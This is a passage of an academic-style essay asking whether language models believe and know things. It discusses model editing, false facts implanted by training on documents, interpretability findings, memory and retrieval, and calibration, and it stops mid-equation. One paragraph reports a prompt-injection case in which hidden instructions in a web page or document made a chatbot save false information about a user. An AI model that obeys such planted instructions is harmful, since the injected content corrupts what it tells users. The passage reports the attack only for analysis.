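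Ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, in both prompted and trained models. The researchers then trained a probe to separate the implanted falsehoods from real facts. It succeeded for most claims but failed for the most plausible ones, including three of the five false claims about events from before the model's training ended. Its successes don't necessarily mean that the model disbelieved those claims, because the fake documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary text does, and the probe may have detected that difference.

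*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries to train a model once so that it treats any false claim in its prompt as it treats facts learned in training. On some tests, this worked almost as well as training separately for each claim, but on others it fell short.

These results weaken any argument that the failures of direct editing show models have no beliefs. When researchers change the text a model is trained on, rather than one table of numbers inside it, the change often spreads roughly as a change of belief would. The false claims are still not knowledge, however firmly the model holds them.

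### The web of belief

In 1983 the philosopher Stephen Stich described Mrs T, an elderly woman who was losing her memory. When asked what had happened to President McKinley, she answered that he had been assassinated, but she couldn't say what an assassination was or whether McKinley was dead. She had known about the assassination since she was a young woman and still gave the right answer, but most people hesitate to say that she still believed it.

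Cases like hers support holism about belief, the view that nobody can have a belief without many others that fit with it. Sartwell relied on this view when he denied that a guess is a belief: "The belief is constituted as a belief within a system of beliefs" (quoted by Fierro and colleagues). W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian compared the system to a web. Evidence can lead people to revise any part of it, but they give up beliefs near the edge, such as where a golfer plays, much more readily than those at the centre, such as how gravity works.

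Applied to model editing, the argument runs as follows:

1. To believe something, one needs enough related beliefs that fit with it.
2. A direct edit often changes a model's answer to one question without correcting its answers to related ones.
3. So such an edit often fails to give the model a new belief.

This seems right about many edits, but it doesn't show that the model had no belief before the edit. A model that puts the Eiffel Tower in Paris may also answer correctly about the river beside it, the language its guides speak and the trains that go there. If a surgeon could alter a woman's memory so that she said McKinley had died of old age, she might still name his assassin. We would attribute the contradiction to the surgery, and wouldn't conclude that she had never believed anything about McKinley.

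A sceptic can make a better argument from the ripple effects. A person's related beliefs usually support one another, and when she notices a conflict she tries to remove it. A model's answers about Paris might agree only because the texts it learned from agreed. If so, nothing in the model keeps those answers consistent, and changing one will not cause the others to change.

The experiments with documents are some evidence against this. Slocum and colleagues found that plausible claims were easy to implant and that absurd ones gave way under questioning, as Quine and Ullian's picture of belief as a web predicts. The difference might also be due to quantity, since a model has read far more about gravity than about any golfer. The model trained on the false law of gravity was also inconsistent. It used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise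 a text that stated it.

### What a rational change of belief would be

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that we often don't know which other answers an edit should change. Complaints about ripple effects depend on that knowledge. The paper lists twelve problems, several of which philosophers had already struggled with for decades.

One problem with editing a new fact into a model is that the fact may leave several possibilities open. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be from the same country, both could be American, both Canadian, or both something else, so a researcher has no correct answer to compare the model's answers with. More drastic changes are even harder to judge. If the moon were made of cheese, the Apollo astronauts might have brought back cheese and lied about it, or there might never have been any moon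 rock to lie about.

The right conclusion also depends on what else one believes. Suppose someone has looked at everything except one hidden object, and every raven so far has been black. If the hidden object turns out to be a green apple, she can be certain that all ravens are black. If billions of other objects were still hidden, the apple would give her almost no evidence. So two people can rationally draw different conclusions from the same apple. To judge whether a model has drawn the right conclusion from an edit, researchers would first need to know its other beliefs, which studies of editing rarely check.

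Perhaps the most awkward problem is that an edit comes with no evidence. A sensible person told by a stranger that the Space Needle is in London would ask how he knows, or wonder whether he means a replica, and would probably go on believing that it is in Seattle. But an editing method counts as successful if the model gives the new answer. It is odd to expect the model to then revise its other beliefs rationally, when rationality would have required it to reject the edit. Nothing in ordinary training clearly teaches a model to revise its beliefs either, since the training text doesn't change in response to what the model has learned.

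To get round some of these problems, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right answer. They trained a small model, with 83 million weights, on sentences about people and things in this world, where some facts made others more probable. For example, where someone studied affected what job she was likely to have. The rule for calculating the probability of a job is

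P(job) = Σ P(job | school) × P(school)

where Σ means adding up the results for every school she might have attended. Suppose an edit makes it 95 per cent likely that a woman went to a certain university, 60 per cent of whose students became politicians. If the figure for the only other school she might have attended is 10 per cent, the probability that she became a politician should now be 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 57.5 per cent.

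The edits always changed the chosen fact. But when the most likely answer to a related question should also have changed, the model gave the new answer 1 per cent of the time. It didn't even start treating the edited sentence as true when the words "is true" followed it. The model was tiny by current standards, and its probabilities had broken simple rules of logic before the edits, so the 1 per cent figure is weak evidence about larger models. The test is a more lasting contribution than the result, because it gives researchers a definite standard for at least some changes of belief.

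### People's beliefs don't always fit together either

A holist who requires too much consistency among beliefs will have to conclude that people have none. The philosopher David Lewis admitted that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He used different pairs of these beliefs on different occasions, and for a long time he didn't notice that the three couldn't all be true.

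What people can recall also depends on how someone asks. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo point out that an English speaker may be stumped when asked for a word that ends in "-mt", but say yes at once when asked whether "dreamt" does. This resembles the reversal curse. A film fan who knows the name of Tom Cruise's mother might well be unable to say who her son is when given only her name.

So a model's knowledge may be patchy and depend on how a question is worded, yet still be knowledge. But the comparison has limits. A person who had just learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies" would rarely have to guess if asked who composed it. Lewis also gave up one of his three beliefs once he saw that they conflicted. A model can sometimes do the same within a conversation, but its weights don't change, so it may give the next user the same conflicting answers.

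### Whether being editable matters

An engineer can make a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by changing one table of numbers. This doesn't show that the model never knew where the tower is, because human memories can be edited too, if less precisely, and we still say that people know things about their childhoods. In the 1990s Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people descriptions of events from their childhoods, one of which, about getting lost in a shopping centre, was made up. About a quarter came to remember the made-up event, at least in part.

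That a model could have been edited matters little if no one edited it. By Nozick's test, we should ask whether an unedited model that learned in the same way would still have put the Eiffel Tower in Paris if the tower had been somewhere else. The model learned from millions of ordinary sentences, whose writers would have put the tower in Rome if it had been there.

The edited facts are the harder case, because some edits are true. If an engineer chose a museum's closing day by tossing a coin and wrote it into a model, the model's answer could be right only by luck, and it wouldn't know the closing day. If she checked with the museum first, a reliabilist could say that the model now knows the day, since edits made this way are usually correct. Keith Lehrer's Truetemp example is a reason to hesitate. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head that gives him accurate beliefs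 about the temperature. Truetemp has no idea why he has these beliefs, and Lehrer thought he therefore doesn't know the temperature.

Anyone who agrees with Lehrer about Mr Truetemp has a reason to doubt that the edited model knows when the museum closes. The same reason applies to many unedited facts, because a model often can't identify their source either. Slocum and colleagues' models mostly kept their false beliefs even after the researchers told them that they had just learned something false. When Loftus and Pickrell told their volunteers that one of the childhood events was invented, 19 of the 24 correctly identified it, though most of them had never claimed to remember it.

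## Whether temporary computation and external memory count

An edit to a model's weights lasts until someone changes them again, but most of the information a model uses in a conversation is lost much sooner. If a user says that her flight leaves at six and she lives an hour from the airport, the model can tell her when to set off. If the software saves nothing, both the flight time and the answer are gone when the conversation ends. The user would probably say that the model knew when her flight was. Whether she is right depends partly on how long something must keep information to know it.

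### Occurrent and dispositional belief

A woman who knows her sister's birthday still knows it when she is thinking about something else. Philosophers call a belief dispositional when a person holds it without thinking about it, and occurrent when it is active in the person's thinking. Her belief about the birthday becomes occurrent when she sees a rack of birthday cards and remembers the date.

A language model's dispositional beliefs might be in its weights and its occurrent beliefs in its activations. This fits Goldstein and Levinstein's contrast between temporary activations and more permanent weights. The mapping works fairly well for the location of the Eiffel Tower. The weights enable the model to answer "Paris" at any time, and information about Paris becomes active when a user asks where the tower is.

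But many activations aren't beliefs. Some track whether a noun is plural, and others represent a false claim that the user wants translated. An active representation of Texas isn't a belief either, because believing something about Texas means taking something to be true of it.

Facts in the context don't fit the mapping. Suppose a user mentions that she is vegetarian, asks twenty questions about tax, and then asks for a recipe. During the tax questions, the model is disposed to take her diet into account, although her diet doesn't affect those answers. That looks like a dispositional belief, but it isn't in the weights. It depends on the conversation's text and on activations, because the software normally keeps some of the values it computed for earlier tokens so that attention can use them later.

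A model's weights may also enable it to work out an answer that isn't stored in them. In 1994 the philosopher Robert Audi distinguished dispositional beliefs, which people already have, from dispositions to believe, which are tendencies to form a belief when the question comes up. Most people would agree at once that a giraffe is taller than a teapot, but few have ever thought about it, and it would be odd to say they had believed it since childhood. A model's quick, correct answer doesn't show whether it had a dispositional belief or only a disposition to believe.

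### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model completed it with "Austin". It could have learned to associate Dallas with Austin directly, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin.

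To find out, the researchers:

1. trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward networks, made of features that people can interpret more easily, such as one that responds to Texas;
2. calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer for this particular sentence;
3. changed groups of features in the original model to check whether they had the effects that these calculations predicted.

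The features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that make the model more likely to name a capital. Together these made "Austin" the likely answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", and when they used ones for Georgia, it answered "Atlanta".

The model had therefore used Texas as an intermediate step without writing the word. But the researchers also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have both worked out the answer and associated the two cities. The substitute network only approximates the original, and the researchers said their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

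Someone can know an answer that they had to compute. A person who multiplies 17 by 6 in her head might add 60 and 42 to get 102. She may never have thought about that product before, but once she has done the sum, she knows the answer. Before the question, the model had at most dispositional beliefs about Dallas and Texas and a disposition to form the belief about Austin. If models can have beliefs at all, it could have come to know the answer about Austin by inferring it.

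The person will usually remember 102 for a few minutes and can say how she got it. The model's answer stays in the context, but the step through Texas doesn't appear in the text, and the model would have to work out the answer again in a new conversation. The person and the model differ here only in what they retain. Someone who did the same sum every morning and forgot the answer by lunch would still know the answer each morning after doing it.

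The route to the answer matters more if one of the facts changes. Suppose a user says that Texas has just moved its capital to Houston. A model that first identifies the state as Texas can use this to change its answer about Dallas, but a direct association between Dallas and Austin would still push it towards the old answer.

### Concepts a model can report and reason with

Lindsey and colleagues' method requires a separate analysis for each prompt. In July 2026, Anthropic published a more general one. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the words the model produces then or later. For each layer they calculate

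J = E[∂h′/∂h]

where h is the list of numbers at that layer and h′ is the list at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The fraction is a table of how much a small change in each number in h changes each number in h′. E means the average over many positions in 1,000 texts. The average matters because it picks out what an activation generally disposes the model to say, and not just its effect in one sentence.

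Multiplying J by the activations gives an estimate of their effect at the last layer. The researchers convert this estimate into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, just as the model does when it predicts the next token. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activations tend to make the model output.

Given the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answered "8". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the sentence nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 similar problems, these swaps produced the intended new answer 54 per cent of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

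Claude also did arithmetic this way. When Opus 4.5 completed "( 4 + 17 ) \* 2 + 7 =", 21 reached the top of the lens's list first, then 42 some layers later, and 49 only near the end. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven" while the model was in the middle of writing "crookedly".

The researchers divided the model's representation of each concept into the part that the lens picks out, which they call the J-space component, and the rest. The J-space component typically accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation. But when they asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, swapping this component for another item's put the new item among the five most likely answers 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest.

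Occurrent belief seems to fit this small set of representations better than it fits activations in general, because people can usually report what they are thinking about and reason from it. One experiment shows why the difference matters. Researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then gave French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in good Spanish when asked, and still detected an inserted French sentence.

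It isn't clear what language the model believed the passage was in. Its answers suggest a different language from the Spanish it wrote in its continuation, much as Ben tells his wife that the bridge is closed and then drives towards it. For a representationalist, the Spanish may come from a separate process that guides writing without being a belief, as a person's grammar does.

Anthropic reports that when researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, it could still recall simple facts and talk normally but lost its higher-order abilities. So the model may be able to name the capital of Texas without the J-space but need it to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas.

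The lens finds only concepts that a single token can express, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. Because it selects representations by their effect on words, they were bound to have some connection with what the model reports. The effects on silent reasoning are more surprising, but many exchanges failed, especially with small numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may not detect them well.

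Anthropic also studied its own models, though it invited outside researchers to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports repeating some of the findings on a model with public weights. Patrick Butlin and three colleagues find strong evidence that some representations are available for reasoning and report, but they want more before concluding that these form a single stream, since the representations might become available through unrelated mechanisms. This may not matter much for ascribing individual beliefs, because a belief about spiders can guide an answer about legs without belonging to a single stream of thought.

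### The same facts in the context and in the weights

Models often use facts someone has just typed more flexibly than facts they learned in training, even though the learned facts would have a better claim to be knowledge if knowledge required long storage. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts either by putting the documents in its context or by fine-tuning it on them, which changes its weights.

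Many of the facts were about invented things, so the model couldn't have learned them earlier. One test was whether the model could infer from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are less dangerous than femp. Other tests required combining facts, such as inferring from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp.

The largest difference was on descriptions of fictional celebrities, which Berglund and colleagues had used to show the reversal curse. With the descriptions in its context, the model got nearly all the reversed questions right. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right, although random guessing among the four names would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model always preferred a name it had been trained to produce, so its score reflects that learned preference as well as a failure to learn the reversed connection.

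The difference was smaller in a more realistic test, for which the researchers replaced the words in facts about 110 kinds of animals and objects with invented ones. The fine-tuned model did better than chance on reversals, perhaps because related facts helped. A model that has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings can infer that eagles are birds from their wings, as well as by reversing the first fact. Having the documents in the context helped very little when they gave only something's broader category and the model had to infer everything else about it.

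Lampinen and colleagues mainly tested one model, which is now old, and the invented words may have affected its reasoning. Their experiment also shows little about well-known facts, which appear in thousands of different sentences in a model's training data. But a model may connect new facts from a few documents best when they are in its context, even though it loses them when the conversation ends. If understanding is a grasp of connections, a model can understand a document better while it is in the context than after training on it.

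People don't have to choose between the two in the same way. Someone who has read an article can recall it a week later and notice a consequence she missed. Lampinen and several colleagues suggested giving models a similar ability in another 2025 paper, "Latent learning". It describes how a system can use its training experiences more flexibly by retrieving the relevant ones and putting them back into the context. In their tests, the retrieval always included the right document, which a real search engine can't guarantee.

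### Memory across conversations

When a chatbot has only a few saved notes, such as "The user is vegetarian", the software can insert all of them into every new conversation. When there are thousands, a retrieval system has to choose among them. It converts each stored passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It then converts the user's message in the same way and copies the passages with the most similar lists into the context. If the user asks for dinner ideas, the system may retrieve the note about their diet, or it may retrieve last month's conversation about restaurants and miss the note.

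Other methods change weights while the model is in use. In *Titans*, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google released at the end of 2024, part of the network works as a memory that keeps learning as it reads. It tries to produce the right value v from a key k, and changes more when it makes a larger error. In a toy version with a single weight M, the error is (Mk − v)² and the update is

M ← M − θ × 2k(Mk − v)

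where θ sets how fast the memory learns. If M starts at 0, k and v are both 1, and θ is 0.25, M becomes 0.5 after one reading and 0.75 after a second. The second reading changes M less because it is less surprising. The full version also lets old information fade.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model read a passage, write out some of its implications, and then train on what it had written. The model then answered questions about the passage, without seeing it, with 47 per cent accuracy, compared with 33.5 per cent after training on the passage alone. But as it learned more passages this way, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones.

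Both were research systems, but they make it harder to match weights with lasting beliefs and activations with passing ones. The memory in *Titans* consists of weights that can change with every sentence, whereas a note that the user is vegetarian might last for years without changing any weight.

### Otto's notebook

In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that information stored outside a person's head can be part of what that person believes. If the same is true of language models, a saved note could be part of what a model believes even though it is outside the network.

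Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

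They didn't think that everything people can look up is something they believe. Otto's notebook qualifies because:

1. it is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant;
2. its information is directly available to him without difficulty;
3. he automatically endorses what he finds in it;
4. he consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is there because he did.

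Notes that the software inserts into every conversation meet the constancy condition at least as well as Otto's notebook does. A retrieval system meets it less well, since it can fail to retrieve a note about the user's diet when she asks for dinner ideas. She can also switch the memory off, after which the chatbot always acts without its notes.

A note is easily available once it is in the context, and the chatbot may have less trouble using it than Otto, who has to find the right page. But a note that is retrieved only when the user happens to word her request the right way is more like one Otto wrote on a scrap of paper and left in a drawer.

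Chatbots usually rely on their notes. If a note records that the user is vegetarian, the chatbot will suggest a lentil curry without checking whether the note is true. It will normally accept a correction if she says she has started eating fish, but Otto would also accept one if a sign on the door showed that the museum had moved.

Past endorsement is the hardest condition to apply. A chatbot may have written the note itself, but often separate software summarises the conversation, and sometimes an attacker supplies the note. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that hidden instructions in a document or web page could make ChatGPT save false information about a user, such as that she was 102 years old. Clark and Chalmers were unsure about this condition, because people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or tampering with their memories. Without the condition,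 though, an attacker could give the chatbot a new belief just by adding a line to a file.

Many philosophers reject the argument even for Otto. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a tool doesn't become part of someone's mind by affecting her thinking, however close the connection. Even if the argument works for Otto, it doesn't automatically extend to a chatbot. Otto already has a mind and wants to see the exhibition, and the notebook only adds to what he believes. If a language model has no beliefs, a file of notes won't give it any. If it does have some, Clark and Chalmers's conditions suggest that a few notes included in every conversation are much better candidates for beliefs than a large archive that the software searches now and then.

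### Whether a chatbot remembers

A chatbot can read a note saying that a user went to Lisbon in May and ask her how the trip was. Reading about a trip isn't normally remembering it, though she may say that the chatbot remembered.

C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher gave an influential account of the difference in "Remembering" (1966). Roughly, a person remembers an event if and only if:

1. she represents it now with reasonable accuracy;
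2. she experienced it in the past;
3. the experience produced some lasting state in her, a memory trace, which helps to produce the present representation in the right way.

A person can remember something without realising that they are remembering. Martin and Deutscher describe a painter who paints a scene he thinks is imaginary but in fact saw as a child. They argue that he is remembering it.

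Another of their examples is closer to a chatbot with notes. Kent sees a car accident and describes it to his friend Gray. A blow to the head later erases Kent's memory of the accident, and Gray tells him what he had said. In time Kent forgets this conversation too, but can still describe the accident accurately. His experience of the accident is one of the causes of his description, but he isn't remembering the accident, because the information reached him through Gray and not through a trace the accident left in him.

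A file of notes plays the same part as Gray. In one conversation, the model processes what the user says about Lisbon, and the software saves a sentence about it. The software then supplies that sentence to the model in the next conversation. The network itself doesn't remember the first conversation. But if the chatbot includes its files, the note could be a memory trace inside it, much as a note in Otto's notebook would be for him on Clark and Chalmers's view.

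The theory gives odd results within a single conversation. If the software has kept the values it computed for the user's first message, the model's reply draws on a state that its earlier processing produced, which looks like a trace. If the software deleted those values to save space and recomputed them from the text, the model would be relearning what the user said, even though its reply could be identical. Some philosophers don't require a trace. Kourken Michaelian, for example, thinks that to remember is to imagine an event from one's past by means of a reliable system. His theory would treat the two replies alike, though it still requires the chatbot to have a past.

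In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory (memory of events in one's own life) from semantic memory (memory of facts). Many people know that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal without remembering when they learned it. What a model retains in its weights resembles semantic memory. Training on a web page may leave a trace, but the model usually can't identify the page, let alone recall coming across it. In the commentary on Anthropic's paper, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache say that Claude has no episodic memory because a conversation doesn't change its long-term connections. They are right that ordinary conversations don't change Claude's weights. But a note recording what happened in a conversation, and when, could serve some of the purposes of episodic memory without giving Claude any experience of reliving the conversation.

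People can know facts without episodic memory. Someone with severe amnesia may be unable to recall a single event from their life and still know that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal.

### Which system knows

Suppose Maya and Tom use the same model at the same time, and each tells it their name. If the model is the knower, it has been told both that the user is called Maya and that the user is called Tom. These statements don't really contradict each other, since they are about different users. But nothing the model writes to Maya depends on what Tom said, so it seems better to say that something in each conversation knows that user's name.

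In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2025) tries to identify what users are talking to. He says a system has "quasi-beliefs" if its behaviour can be interpreted as though it had beliefs, whether or not it does. This lets him ask which system has quasi-beliefs without first settling whether a machine can believe anything.

The hardware is a poor candidate for what a user talks to, because a data centre may process the user's first message on one machine and the second on another, and either machine may also be working on someone else's conversation. Chalmers concludes that people talk to a virtual entity bound to a thread, a series of exchanges that shares a memory of the conversation. He compares it to an online shopping basket, which has no single physical location because computers in different places may store and update it. A customer can still put a book in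 the basket today and find it there tomorrow.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, criticizes this account for focusing on mechanics and leaving out phenomenology, what experience is like. That would be a serious omission if the question were whether anyone is there to talk to. It matters less for knowledge, unless knowledge requires experience, which reliabilists, for example, deny.

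Threads do have problems of their own. If Maya edits her third message, there may be two threads with the same beginning, and equal reason to regard either as the one that learned her name. If the company replaces the model halfway through, the thread will still contain her name but may no longer give the right birthplace for a minor official. So a thread's knowledge of facts like the birthplace depends on weights that aren't part of its record. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly think that questions about representation mainly concern the model, while questions about dispositions to act mainly concern the chatbot that developers build from it.

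It is therefore reasonable to let the fact in question determine which system we say knows it. If a model knows that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal, its weights explain how, and every conversation can use them. The system that knows when Maya's flight leaves may be a single conversation. If the chatbot still knows her name next month, the system that knows it must include the chatbot's files, because neither the weights nor a new conversation would supply the name without them.

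Chen and colleagues extend this to what they call a distributed system, in which a model and a person, or several models and their tools, may together understand something that none of them understands alone. They compare this to asking whether the scientific community understands consciousness. They also note that a product with one name may send different questions to different models. If Maya asks such a product twice for the capital of Portugal and gets different answers, she can't tell whether the answers came from one model or two.

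## Whether models know what they know

If the chatbot could flag its guesses, Maya would know which answer about the capital of Portugal to trust. People can usually tell, at least roughly, when they are guessing. Someone may be sure of her own phone number but aware that her figure for the population of Bolivia is a guess. A model that couldn't make this distinction might still know some of its answers, unless knowing something requires knowing that one knows it.

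### Knowing that one knows

Philosophers call this requirement the KK principle: if S knows that p, then S knows that S knows that p. Jaakko Hintikka defended it in 1962 for a strong sense of "know". The principle is very demanding because it also applies to each new piece of knowledge it requires. Anyone who knows where her keys are must also know that she knows it, know that she knows that she knows it, and so on without end. The principle also seems to rule out knowledge in dogs and babies, who presumably have no thoughts about knowledge.

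Reliabilists reject the principle because they count a true belief from a reliable process as knowledge, whatever the believer thinks of the process. Williamson rejects it too, because human judgement has a margin of error. A woman looking at a distant tree 20 metres tall can know that it is taller than 5 metres, but not that it is taller than 19.9. The greatest height she can know it exceeds is somewhere in between, but her eyesight isn't precise enough to show her where. Near that limit, she can know that the tree is taller than a given height without being able to know that she knows it.

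Internalists hold that whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer, and some of them require something close to the KK principle. In 1980 Laurence BonJour described Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he is one or that clairvoyance is possible. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. BonJour thought this belief unjustified, because Norman has no reason to think that beliefs like it are likely to be true. Other internalists require the believer to have evidence for the belief, but not to know that the evidence is good enough.

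Suppose a model answers every factual question in the same assured tone and is right 95 per cent of the time. If it has beliefs at all, a reliabilist can say that it knows most of what it gets right. BonJour would compare it to Norman, his imagined clairvoyant, who is reliable but lacks knowledge because he has no reason to think he is reliable.

The reliabilist, however, faces what philosophers call the generality problem. The 95 per cent might combine near-perfect answers about capital cities with very poor ones about the birthdays of minor officials. A lucky right answer about a birthday then comes from a reliable process if we count all the model's answers, but not if we count only those about birthdays. If the model were less confident about the birthdays, the reliabilist would have a principled way to separate the two groups, and the internalist would have a candidate for the reason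 that Norman lacks.

### Calibration

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days for which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, on 20 per cent of the days for which she gives a 20 per cent chance, and so on. The statistician Philip Dawid stated this requirement in 1982. For a system that answers questions, it is

P(correct | confidence = t) = t, for every t.

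Researchers usually measure how far a model is from perfect calibration with expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the proportion of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Another common measure is the Brier score, the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better on both measures.

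Here is how three imaginary systems might do on 100 true-or-false questions:

| System | Confidence | Right answers | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% on 60 questions, 60% on 40 | 54 and 24 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Coin-tossing | 50% on all | 50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Overconfident | 98% on all | 82 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The coin-tossing system is perfectly calibrated even though all its answers are guesses, while the overconfident system gets the most answers right of the three despite being badly calibrated.

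Calibration doesn't guarantee that a system can tell its good answers from its bad ones. A system that got 78 of 100 answers right and gave 78 per cent as its confidence every time would have no calibration error, but nobody could use its confidence to find the 22 mistakes. To know what it knows, a system also has to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

### Where the confidence comes from

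A model's confidence can mean at least three things. One is the probability it computes for a token. A probability of 0.97 for "Lisbon" after "The capital of Portugal is" looks like confidence in the fact. But the probability of a longer reply also depends on its wording. A model might divide its probability between "It's Lisbon" and "Lisbon is the capital", making each sentence fairly improbable even though both give the same answer.

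A user can also ask the model how sure it is. The reply, such as "95 per cent", is also generated text, like the answer. It might draw on the same internal state as the answer, or it might only reflect how confident people usually sound on the subject.

The third kind of confidence is agreement across repeated answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since he was born in the autumn. Any one of these answers might have seemed confident, but their disagreement shows that the model was guessing.

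Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measure. They have the model answer a question several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and calculate

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all ten answers mean "Lisbon", H is 0, however varied the wording. If five give one date, three another and two a third, H is about 1.5. Ten different dates give 3.3. The method is meant for arbitrary mistakes, which change from one attempt to the next. It can't detect a falsehood that the model has learned firmly and repeats every time.

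### What researchers have measured

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that their larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. For open questions, they had a model propose an answer and then give the probability that it was true, which also worked fairly well. They trained models to estimate, before proposing an answer, how likely they were to know it. These estimates rose, as they should, when the context included a relevant document, but they were poorly calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of task.

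A year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was very well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but much less so after post-training. Its expected calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.074. This makes sense because pretraining rewards a model for giving each continuation a probability that matches how often it occurs. Reinforcement learning instead rewards answers that score well, so it can push nearly all the probability onto one answer.

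Post-training doesn't necessarily destroy the information. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compares four models' stated confidence with their token probabilities, adjusted to fit the models' accuracy on other questions. The calibration error was 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for the adjusted probabilities. When the models could later decline to answer, both measures helped predict which questions they would decline.

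Asking models to decline questions they would get wrong is a more practical test than asking them for a percentage confidence, and they do better than chance. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models first had to answer every question and could then abstain. In all 16 combinations of model and test, they abstained more often on questions they had got wrong. However, their stated confidence tracked how committed they were to an answer more closely than whether it was right.

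Results for recent models vary widely. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, and was if anything underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Two models did better than the only human tester. Larger models and longer reasoning generally improved calibration, but newer models weren't always better than older ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol was much like the overconfident system in the table. According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), it stated a confidence of 90 per cent or more for nearly every answer. In the easier of two conditions, it gave 123 such answers with an average confidence of 98.5 per cent, and 83 per cent of them were right. In the harder condition, where the evidence was buried, it gave 118 with an average confidence of 98.4 per cent, and 81 per cent were right. Claude Fable 5 varied its confidence more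 and was close to calibrated in the easier condition.

A user who knew GPT-5.6 Sol's record could treat "98 per cent" as meaning about 82 per cent, which would give her a more accurate idea of the risk. But she would have to make the same correction to almost every answer, so it wouldn't help her find the wrong ones.

### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, have tried to explain why models state falsehoods instead of admitting ignorance. One part of their explanation is statistical and concerns pretraining, and the other concerns how developers test models.

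The statistical part builds on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species she saw. The chance that her next bird will belong to a species she hasn't seen is then about 20 per cent. Similarly, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, there are probably many more that don't appear at all. A base model imitates its training text, so it will sometimes produce a birthday for someone whose birthday isn't there. It can't work out the date from a pattern, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

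Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this for arbitrary facts, meaning facts that nobody could infer from other facts. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ is a measure of miscalibration. If s is 0.2, m is 364, N is 100 million and δ is 0, the right-hand side is

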